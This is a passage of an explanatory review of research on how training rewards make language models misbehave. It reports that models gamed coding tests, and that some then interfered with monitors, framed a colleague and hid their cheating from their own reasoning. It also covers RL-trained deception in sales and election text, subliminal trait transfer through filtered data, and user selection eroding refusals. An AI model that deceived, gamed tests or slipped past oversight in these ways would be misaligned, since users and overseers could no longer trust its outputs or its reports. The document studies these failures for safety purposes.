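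The trained models competed against their untrained selves on 1,024 new examples of each task, so a model with no advantage would win 50% of the time. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for deceptive content. The results for the second method were:

| Task and type of deception | Model | Gain in contests won, in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
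|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. Many of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The judge also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements. El and Zou count this as a fault, though not everyone would.

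The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% of posts (about 17) to 4.8% (about 49). It omits Llama's 29% fall in disinformation on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. The election figures come from two different models. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four extra pitches out of 1,024.

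Deception was also probably not what won people over. By the judge's count, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were deceptive rose by only 0.3 percentage points after training. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would account for 0.3 of the 5.9 points that the model gained. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A company could therefore in principle remove the deception and keep most of the gain, which makes the result less bleak than the paper's title, which refers to sacrificing everything else to compete. The result is still a warning, because training made the models less truthful in most cases even though lying barely helped them.

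The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of a short biography. The models gained at least as much approval on most tasks, and misrepresentation and populism each rose by nearly a fifth on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. Because the two simulated audiences gave such different results, results with a real audience could easily differ from both.

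El and Zou tested one of their models on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its result with the simulated audience. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carries over to people, at least for sales. The test does not show that people would reward the false claims, because participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. A customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real feedback of this kind might reduce the problem.

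Later experiments have given mixed results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also reports that misconduct can emerge when RL rewards persuasion alone, without any instruction to misbehave, and that safeguards can reduce it. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of RL had no statistically clear effect on the rate of deception, which rose by two points when the reward favoured the business and fell by two when it favoured honesty. The effect might have grown with more training, since 50 steps is a short run, but the result suggests that rewarding a commercial goal does not make every model deceptive straight away.

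### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model cannot earn reward from an automatic test by flattery, as it can from a user, but it can sometimes make the testing software record a pass for a program that does not work. RL will reinforce this as readily as an honest solution. The cheating is a nuisance in itself, but a more serious problem is that a model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere.

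In 2025 Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write insecure code, and it began to lie and give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. One interpretation is that the model learns to write bad code and also takes on the character of an assistant who would write it. However, these training examples were deliberately bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen when a model discovers misconduct for itself because RL rewards it.

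The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reproduced the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises Anthropic's design. Anthropic taught the model three ways to cheat the testing software, either by describing them in its system prompt or by training it on invented news articles, blog posts and research papers about them. It then trained the model with RL on coding tasks that it had used in real training and that could be cheated in these ways. According to the summary, models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

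Those tests included opportunities to interfere with a monitoring system and to get a colleague blamed for something, as well as questions about the model's goals and values. Neither kind of misconduct would have earned a reward in the coding tasks.

Because outsiders cannot retrain Claude, AISI used four models with public weights: two from the Olmo 3 family, which also has public training data, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. AISI's most valuable addition was a comparison group that went through the same RL with the loopholes closed. Any difference between the two groups should come from the cheating rather than from RL or coding practice in general.

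All four models learned to cheat in most runs when the system prompt described the tricks, even though the prompt also told them not to cheat. The wider misconduct was less consistent. The four most misaligned models from these runs misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of cases, averaged over six tests. Training on documents gave higher averages, from 5.7% to 12.8%, but only in the Olmo models, because the GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat that way. The model with the highest average failed the test about blaming a colleague 65% of the time, but misbehaved in 5.5% of cases or fewer on every other test. When the researchers used the documents and the prompt together, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than before.

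Golechha and colleagues concluded that cheating appeared consistently but wider misalignment did not. Their result may differ from Anthropic's partly because AISI's judge counted only clearly malicious answers, after the original judge had sometimes labelled gibberish or confusion as malicious. The models may also be less prone to wider misalignment. When the team trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, using Betley and colleagues' method, its misalignment score rose by only about four points.

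AISI also found that in two of the four models, training on documents about cheating increased misalignment before any RL had taken place, although Anthropic had reported no such effect. For those models, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of RL, because it would include misalignment caused by the documents. Olmo 32B still misbehaved significantly more than the comparison group trained with the loopholes closed, so cheating did contribute. The result for the smaller Olmo model was less clear.

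*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), from a separate group, obtained a firmer result. It introduced a simple set of tasks with loopholes and averaged four or five RL runs for each condition. Cheating increased misalignment whether the model had learned about the loopholes from its prompt or from documents. In this experiment too, the documents alone increased misalignment somewhat.

The experiments make it fairly likely that rewarding a narrow shortcut can damage a model's behaviour more widely, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models and tests. They are weak evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers built or kept the loopholes and gave the models the tricks. AISI argues that the document method is plausible, since real training data could easily include articles about reward hacking and may already do so. But AISI trained on around 70,000 such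 documents, usually with no ordinary text mixed in, which is a far higher concentration than in a normal collection of web pages.

### Detecting the misconduct

Standard tests missed much of the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues' training had produced. They gave their models one test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which check for behaviour such as changing a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely moved, even for models trained with users who all rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. A general test is unlikely to include the clue that sets off the behaviour, and a model that encourages a gambler to keep betting may still answer quiz questions honestly. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each release will help only if the tests resemble the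 conversations in which training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked one of their models to write out its motives in private before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which the team called "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The model had not been trained on written reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of learning to give the advice. In some of AISI's runs, models worked through a coding problem honestly in their reasoning, then cheated in the answer without having mentioned it.

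Golechha and colleagues at AISI also found hints that telling a model in its prompt that it was being tested reduced misconduct more than telling it to behave well. They are not confident in this result, which comes from small samples and only two models.

### Repairing the model

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing safety data, which gave examples of good behaviour, into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations remained common even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The models did improve on the standard tests, so the added data made the remaining harmful behaviour harder to detect with those tests.

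This result is relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's thumbs-up signal but does not settle it. OpenAI's primary reward could directly penalise a flattering answer. The safety data added in the experiment consisted of other conversations, so it did not penalise the model for encouraging a particular gambler.

Filtering comes closer to that kind of direct opposition. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one that added the rejected replies to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed the worst replies, but the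 model learned to produce harmful ones from the borderline cases that remained.

Safety training can also fail to fully correct a model that is already misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that when MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model ordinary training on human feedback, it still misbehaved in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they misbehaved when a prompt contained reminders of the code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

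Mixing good and bad examples from the beginning had much the same effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it had to use the code format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones, so a clean test result may mean only that the test didn't include the topic or format of the bad examples.

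The most promising repair is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but it no longer breaks a rule by doing so. When a model is told not to cheat and then rewarded for cheating, it is in effect trained to disobey. If emergent misalignment occurs because the model comes to act like an assistant who breaks rules, allowing the cheating removes the cause.

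MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced the spread of misconduct, and Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. *Shallow Beliefs* independently confirmed the reduction, but AISI could not confirm it when training Olmo 7B with six different instructions. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when asked to cheat and latest when told not to. On two of the tests, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct. A reply in the discussion of Golechha and colleagues' post agrees that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from these results.

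Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also hide the problem. Their models behaved well in ordinary tests, but a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct, even if its meaning was the opposite. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the models learned from their own outputs or wrote out their reasoning, both of which are likely in Anthropic's training. The experiments used fine-tuning rather than RL, so they raise a doubt about Anthropic's models but do not show that those models have the fault. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such remedies worth using because the remedies often reduced misconduct even when the trigger was present.

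*Shallow Beliefs* tried to achieve the same result by training the model on documents instead of instructing it. The model seemed to accept the intended belief, but cheating still led to wider misconduct. The documents could influence what the model learned from RL when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an existing one.

Closing the loopholes also reduced misalignment in that experiment. It is the simplest remedy because the model never earns a reward for cheating, but it works only for loopholes that somebody has found. User approval may have no loophole to close, because the weakness lies in what people like to hear, which a developer cannot change. The developer can still give user ratings less influence, check them against other evidence, or leave them out of training, as Mowshowitz proposed.

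## How a rewarded habit spread through several GPT-5 models

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the reward and looked for harmful effects, but OpenAI produced a similar case by accident. Between November 2025 and April 2026, its GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, usually as metaphors in answers about something else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had written for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

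The habit was harmless, but it is unusually easy to study because a simple word search can count mentions of goblins in millions of answers. Sycophancy is harder to measure because identifying it takes judgement. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to make the models talk about goblins, and few users were asking about them, so neither deliberate design nor user demand is an obvious explanation for the increase.

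### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It now says that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

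The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user pants2 complained of seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation and gave examples such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to use playful language to undercut pretension.

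Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, and the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses thus mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the figure doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about different things. In addition, a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality.

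OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. Mentions would have dropped even if the model's weights had not changed. If Nerdy's users had started seeing goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, the company's coding assistant, and added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction was public because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version. It appears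 twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

Wired reported the instruction that day, and OpenAI published its explanation the next. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that, in between, Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins".

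### How the reward spread the word

OpenAI had used RL to train its models to adopt the Nerdy personality, with a reward signal meant to encourage that style. To find out why the models were mentioning goblins, it compared sampled outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Because the outputs being compared were for the same task, the difference was less likely to come from the subject matter.

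If the reward had nothing to do with creatures, about half the datasets should have shown higher scores for them. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that could produce 76.2% (16 out of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets, 16 or more would show higher scores by chance about 1.3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because OpenAI picked out the Nerdy reward after looking at several. OpenAI has also not published how much the scores differed.

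RL could have reinforced mentions of goblins even if the reward wasn't aimed at them. When an answer that mentions a goblin is rewarded for being playful, the mention is reinforced too, as a compliment at the end of a useful reply would be. The Nerdy prompt probably helped by making creature metaphors common enough for RL to reinforce.

OpenAI thinks that the habit then grew through a loop with five steps:

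1. The company rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's sampled outputs.
4. The company uses some of those outputs as SFT examples.
5. The model learns to imitate the examples and produces the tic even more readily.

The fourth step matters most for later models. Until then, the habit depends on a reward that the company can switch off. Once the outputs are in the SFT data, any model trained on them will learn to imitate the habit, whatever its own rewards are. Suppose a goblin appears in one in 10,000 human-written examples and one in 100 of a model's outputs, and the next model's examples are one-fifth those outputs and four-fifths human-written. About 0.21% of the examples then contain a goblin, roughly 21 times the human rate, before the next model has had any RL. The effect of repeating this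 cycle many times depends on how much fresh human text enters each round.

### Why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it also had to explain the goblins in other conversations. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from conversations with the prompt to those without it.

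A simple formula shows why a rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt is a sign of transfer. Suppose the probability of a goblin appearing in an answer is roughly e^(s + c), where s is the model's general tendency to use the word and c is the extra tendency that a particular prompt creates. If training raises s by d, it multiplies the probability by e^d under every prompt. The share of answers that mention goblins might rise from 2% to 6% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. If training had raised the tendency just under the Nerdy prompt, only c would have changed, and the rate elsewhere would have stayed at 0.02%.

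But anything else that raised s would have produced the same parallel trends. For example, another reward might have slightly favoured colourful metaphors in all conversations, or the SFT data might already have contained them. As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI does not report a training run without the suspect reward. Its explanation is nevertheless more convincing this time, because it found a specific reward that scored creature words higher and measured the change during training.

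OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had the habit because its training began before the company had found the cause. A search of the model's SFT data turned up many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and then similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This is consistent with the loop, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the SFT data. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had also trained on the Nerdy reward before the company removed it. If it had, RL may have directly caused some of the increase.

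Frequent releases helped the habit persist. OpenAI had counted mentions of goblins in November, but it traced them to the Nerdy personality only after launching GPT-5.4 in March, and by then it was already training the next model. Releasing the models also helped the company find the cause, because the key evidence came from production traffic.

### What outsiders could confirm

Most of the figures come from OpenAI, which has not published the underlying data. Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI's account lacks absolute rates and confidence intervals and does not separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the SFT data. Without an absolute rate, nobody can tell how common goblins became after a 175% increase.

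The best independent evidence is from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. Arena plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and said its own traffic confirmed the habit. It did not use the instruction that banned mentions of creatures, so its users saw how GPT-5.5 behaved without it.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which also quotes Arena's statement, describes one tester's attempt to reproduce the habit. The tester spent about an hour on it and had much less success. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. An open question about fantasy and adventure, put to five models, produced two mentions of goblins in 50 answers. The tester initially took this as evidence against an explanation based on human feedback,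 but changed their mind after OpenAI published its own explanation.

These tests probably failed because they measured the wrong behaviour. They involved naming a creature on request, but people had complained about goblins used as metaphors in explanations of ovens or insurance exclusions. Williams and colleagues' standard sycophancy tests had missed harmful behaviour for the same reason.

*the goblins are the paperclips* calls the episode the cleanest evidence available for the mechanism behind Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything else to do so. The episode supports the modest part of that argument, that optimising for one quality can produce another that nobody wanted, even in settings where nobody rewarded it. It isn't evidence that a model would pursue such a goal against people's wishes. Calling it the cleanest evidence is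 also too generous, because the UK AI Security Institute's experiments had a comparison group and OpenAI's investigation apparently did not.

### Whether filtering the data removes the habit

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. A filter like this stops the next model from imitating the words directly, but it may not remove everything the earlier model passes on, because a model can transmit a trait through data that contain no reference to it.

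Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the prompt about cats, but it becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

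In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student shared a base model or closely matched each other's behaviour. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical reason, which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose that the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is:

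Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student at least partly in the direction that made the teacher love cats, unless the change had no effect on the numbers. The calculation does not show whether the student moves far enough to acquire the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and movement in that direction is no longer guaranteed.

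Later experiments confirmed the basic effect, but their results differed on when it occurs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Alibaba's Qwen, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute and trains a small set of additional weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student chose wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

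Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, and between models with different starting points, although their main models had only 160 million weights. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students beat every student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared base model may therefore not be necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

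One experiment by Tang and colleagues resembled OpenAI's filtering. A student model wrote text and learned from a teacher model's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train one model from another. When the researchers excluded animal names from this training, transfer of a preference for bears fell sharply but did not vanish. By analogy, removing creature words should eliminate most mentions of goblins but might leave a weak tendency to mention them. The strength of that tendency would depend partly on whether OpenAI's successive models share a base model. OpenAI's account does not include this information or any results from a model trained on the filtered data.

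GPT-5.5's training data contained the words openly, so subliminal learning isn't needed to explain its habit. Subliminal learning matters more for traits that are harmful or hard to name. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that student models acquired a teacher model's preference for dolphins from faithful paraphrases of other text, with a gain of 18.1 percentage points even when the text contradicted that preference. A filter that looks for a trait's content would let such data through.

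A trait can also survive several rounds of such training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten successive generations of Qwen, each from the same base model and only on numbers produced by the previous generation. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1%. These rates may not be typical, because two of the three original teachers were picked for how much of their output passed the filter. When the system prompt was removed, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the model still showed a shift towards them, so a trait may remain even when it no longer appears in the output.

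Counting a single word may also miss a habit that has changed form. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models can acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, sometimes more strongly. Bogdanovici similarly predicts that a model without goblins would develop another stylistic marker.

Researchers are testing other defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and prevents hidden transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), however, finds that methods that trace a behaviour back to particular training examples do not reliably filter out such transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for undesirable traits. Developers would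 still have to know which traits to test for. OpenAI included goblins in its November check only because a researcher had happened to notice a few.

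## When each model is trained on what users kept from the last one

OpenAI blames its models' goblins on a loop that began with a reward the company had written. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, argue that such a loop needs no written reward. People keep and publish the chatbot answers that work for them, and developers later train new models on web text that includes those answers. Corrêa and colleagues consider this a form of RL even if nobody runs an RL algorithm. The implicit reward is whatever led people to keep one answer and discard another.

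This loop may already exist. Corrêa and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text from after GPT-3's release, including text people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share. To study the loop under controlled conditions, the researchers replaced the users with a program that checks answers.

### The cycle and the proof

Each generation of the model goes through four steps:

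1. The model attempts a fixed set of planning tasks. For each task it writes a trace, which contains its reasoning and a proposed plan.
2. The checker marks each trace as valid or invalid, and the researchers discard the invalid ones.
3. The researchers add the valid traces from all earlier generations. If a task has several, they keep the one with the shortest plan, or the one with the least reasoning if there is a tie.
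4. They fine-tune a model on this collection with SFT, which produces the next generation.

The proof compares the fourth step with REINFORCE, the basic RL algorithm whose formula appeared earlier. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a valid trace and 0 for an invalid one, and that N₊ of the model's N traces are valid. REINFORCE averages over all N traces, but multiplying by zero removes the invalid ones:

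RL step = (1/N) × the sum of ∇ log π(y | x) over the valid traces

SFT makes the same adjustment without the reward, so if its examples are the N₊ valid traces:

SFT step = (1/N₊) × the sum of ∇ log π(y | x) over the valid traces

The two sums are the same, so the RL step equals the SFT step multiplied by N₊/N and changes the weights in the same direction. In one of the experiments, the original model solved 52 of 1,000 tasks, which would make the SFT step about 19 times as large as the RL step at the same learning rate. The invalid traces don't contribute directly to either step, and become rarer only because the valid ones become more probable.

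This algebra was already known. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes fine-tuning on successful answers as SFT weighted by reward, and lists several methods from 2022 and 2023 that follow the same pattern. Developers used those methods deliberately to improve their models. Corrêa and colleagues' contribution is to suggest that the same thing could happen unintentionally, through ordinary product use.

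The equality is exact only while the model in training is still the one that wrote the traces. After one step it is a slightly different model, and an RL algorithm would collect new traces, whereas SFT continues with the old ones. A standard inequality shows how much of the result survives. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, and the two sides are equal when u = 1. Taking u as the ratio of a trace's new probability to its old one gives:

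J(new model) ≥ average over the old model's traces of R × (1 + log(π_new / π_old))

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a more general form of this bound. The right-hand side starts out equal to the old model's average reward, and SFT on valid traces increases the right-hand side, so with enough data this training should not reduce the average reward. But *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarises work by Qin and Springenberg showing that the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the source of its examples. SFT then becomes a less reliable substitute for RL.

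### Traces from earlier generations

The collection also contains traces that other versions of the model wrote. Corrêa and colleagues handle these with importance weights, which correct for the fact that one model produced the data and another is learning from it. If a fraction λ of the valid traces comes from another model, with probabilities π_other, then each valid trace has an effective reward proportional to:

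(1 − λ) + λ × π_other(y | x) / π(y | x)

Suppose half the traces come from the other model. A valid trace that both models are equally likely to write has a weight of 1. If the other model writes it 10% of the time and the current model 2% of the time, the weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. The effective reward therefore favours valid answers that the other model gives more often than the current model does, rather than being simply 1 or 0. Strictly, the ratio should also include a constant for the two models' different overall success rates. Corrêa and colleagues omit this constant, which affects only how much the other model's traces count as a group.

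The weights matter more in practice than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes fine-tuning each generation to produce the next, but according to the appendix, the researchers retrained the original model each time on all the traces collected so far. So only the first generation learned entirely from traces written by its own starting model. By the fifth, the original model was learning mostly from traces written by its more capable successors, which is closer to learning from a teacher than to ordinary RL.

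The proof also leaves out the rule in step 3 about keeping the shortest plan. If a task has one valid plan of 10 steps and another of 14, both earn a reward of 1 in the proof. Under the rule, the longer plan counts only until some generation finds the shorter one, so its reward depends on what else is in the collection, whereas in REINFORCE the reward depends only on the task and the answer. The rule also keeps exactly one example for each solved task, however often the model solves it.

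Corrêa and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they say the whole cycle is a special case of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. When they kept several traces for each task, which is closer to what the proof describes, the models did worse. Their main conclusion still holds, because the rule is another form of selection that adds a preference for short plans to the implicit reward.

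### The planning experiment

The team tested the cycle on Qwen3 4B, a small open model with four billion weights, using three kinds of puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of up to 10 blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five robots that collect samples and take pictures on Mars. In Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes around a grid, where a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Each puzzle had 1,000 tasks, and a checking program from planning competitions judged the plans. The team trained a separate model for each puzzle over five generations and repeated the process three times.

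| Puzzle | Solved by original model | Solved by generation 1 | Solved by generation 3 | Solved by generation 5 | Increase by generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

These are averages over the three runs. The percentage increases are large partly because the original model performed so poorly, and even the best model in the table failed about four-fifths of its tasks. The later models were also more consistent, with the number of Rovers tasks solved in all three runs rising from 1 to 105.

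The models were trained and tested on the same 1,000 tasks, so they could have memorised plans, but they appear to have done much more than that. The first Blocksworld generation learned from about 52 solved tasks and then solved about 110, so at least half of its successes were on tasks for which it had seen no solution. The fifth generation trained on 356 traces, each for a different task, but solved only 154 tasks, so it failed at least 200 tasks for which its training data had included a valid plan. A separate set of unseen tasks would still have been a better test of how far the skill extends.

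Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long, so the longer plans seem to come from harder tasks. The length of the models' reasoning changed little, although RL often makes it longer.

The most informative comparison was with a Blocksworld model trained without the checker's selection. This model improved from 52 solved tasks to 79.3, while the model trained with selection reached 154 using only 356 traces to the other's 4,017. About a quarter of the improvement therefore didn't depend on selecting valid answers. Corrêa and colleagues attribute that part to better command of the planning language and the instructions. The remaining three-quarters is the best evidence that selection, and not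 just more practice, changed the model.

### From a checker to users

The experiment shows that repeated selection by an exact checker can improve planning, but the safety argument is about selection by users. In ordinary RL, developers choose the reward and can include safety in it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that if users' choices act as the reward, developers cannot easily inspect or control it, and it may push the model against its safety training. A biased checker could also add a little more bias with each generation.

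Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100. If people publish only the answers they wanted, every published example shows the model complying, even though it normally refuses. A developer who trains the next model on those examples teaches it to comply, even without writing a reward for compliance.

Whether this would outweigh safety training depends on quantities that are not in the proof. Published answers may be a small part of the training data, developers can filter them, and each new model normally goes through its own safety training. Publication is also a much less consistent signal than a checker's verdict, because people may publish answers for being striking as much as for being useful. In April 2025, for example, people shared GPT-4o's most flattering replies to mock them, and a program collecting web text would not necessarily detect the mockery.

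Corrêa and colleagues measured how many tasks the models solved, how long the plans were and how much reasoning the models wrote. They did not measure refusals, honesty or any other safety property, so their safety argument is a plausible extension of the planning result that they did not test.

There is a more direct theory of selection by users. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, start from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures and lets the user choose one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on them. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose at random but favour outputs with a higher reward r. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, one round of selection and retraining multiplies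 the probability of each output by e^r and then rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to:

p₀(x) × e^(t·r(x))

where p₀ is the original model's probability. Standard RL from human feedback gives the same formula when the penalty for drifting away from the original model has strength 1/t. Each round of retraining therefore has the same effect as loosening that penalty, although nobody has changed a setting.

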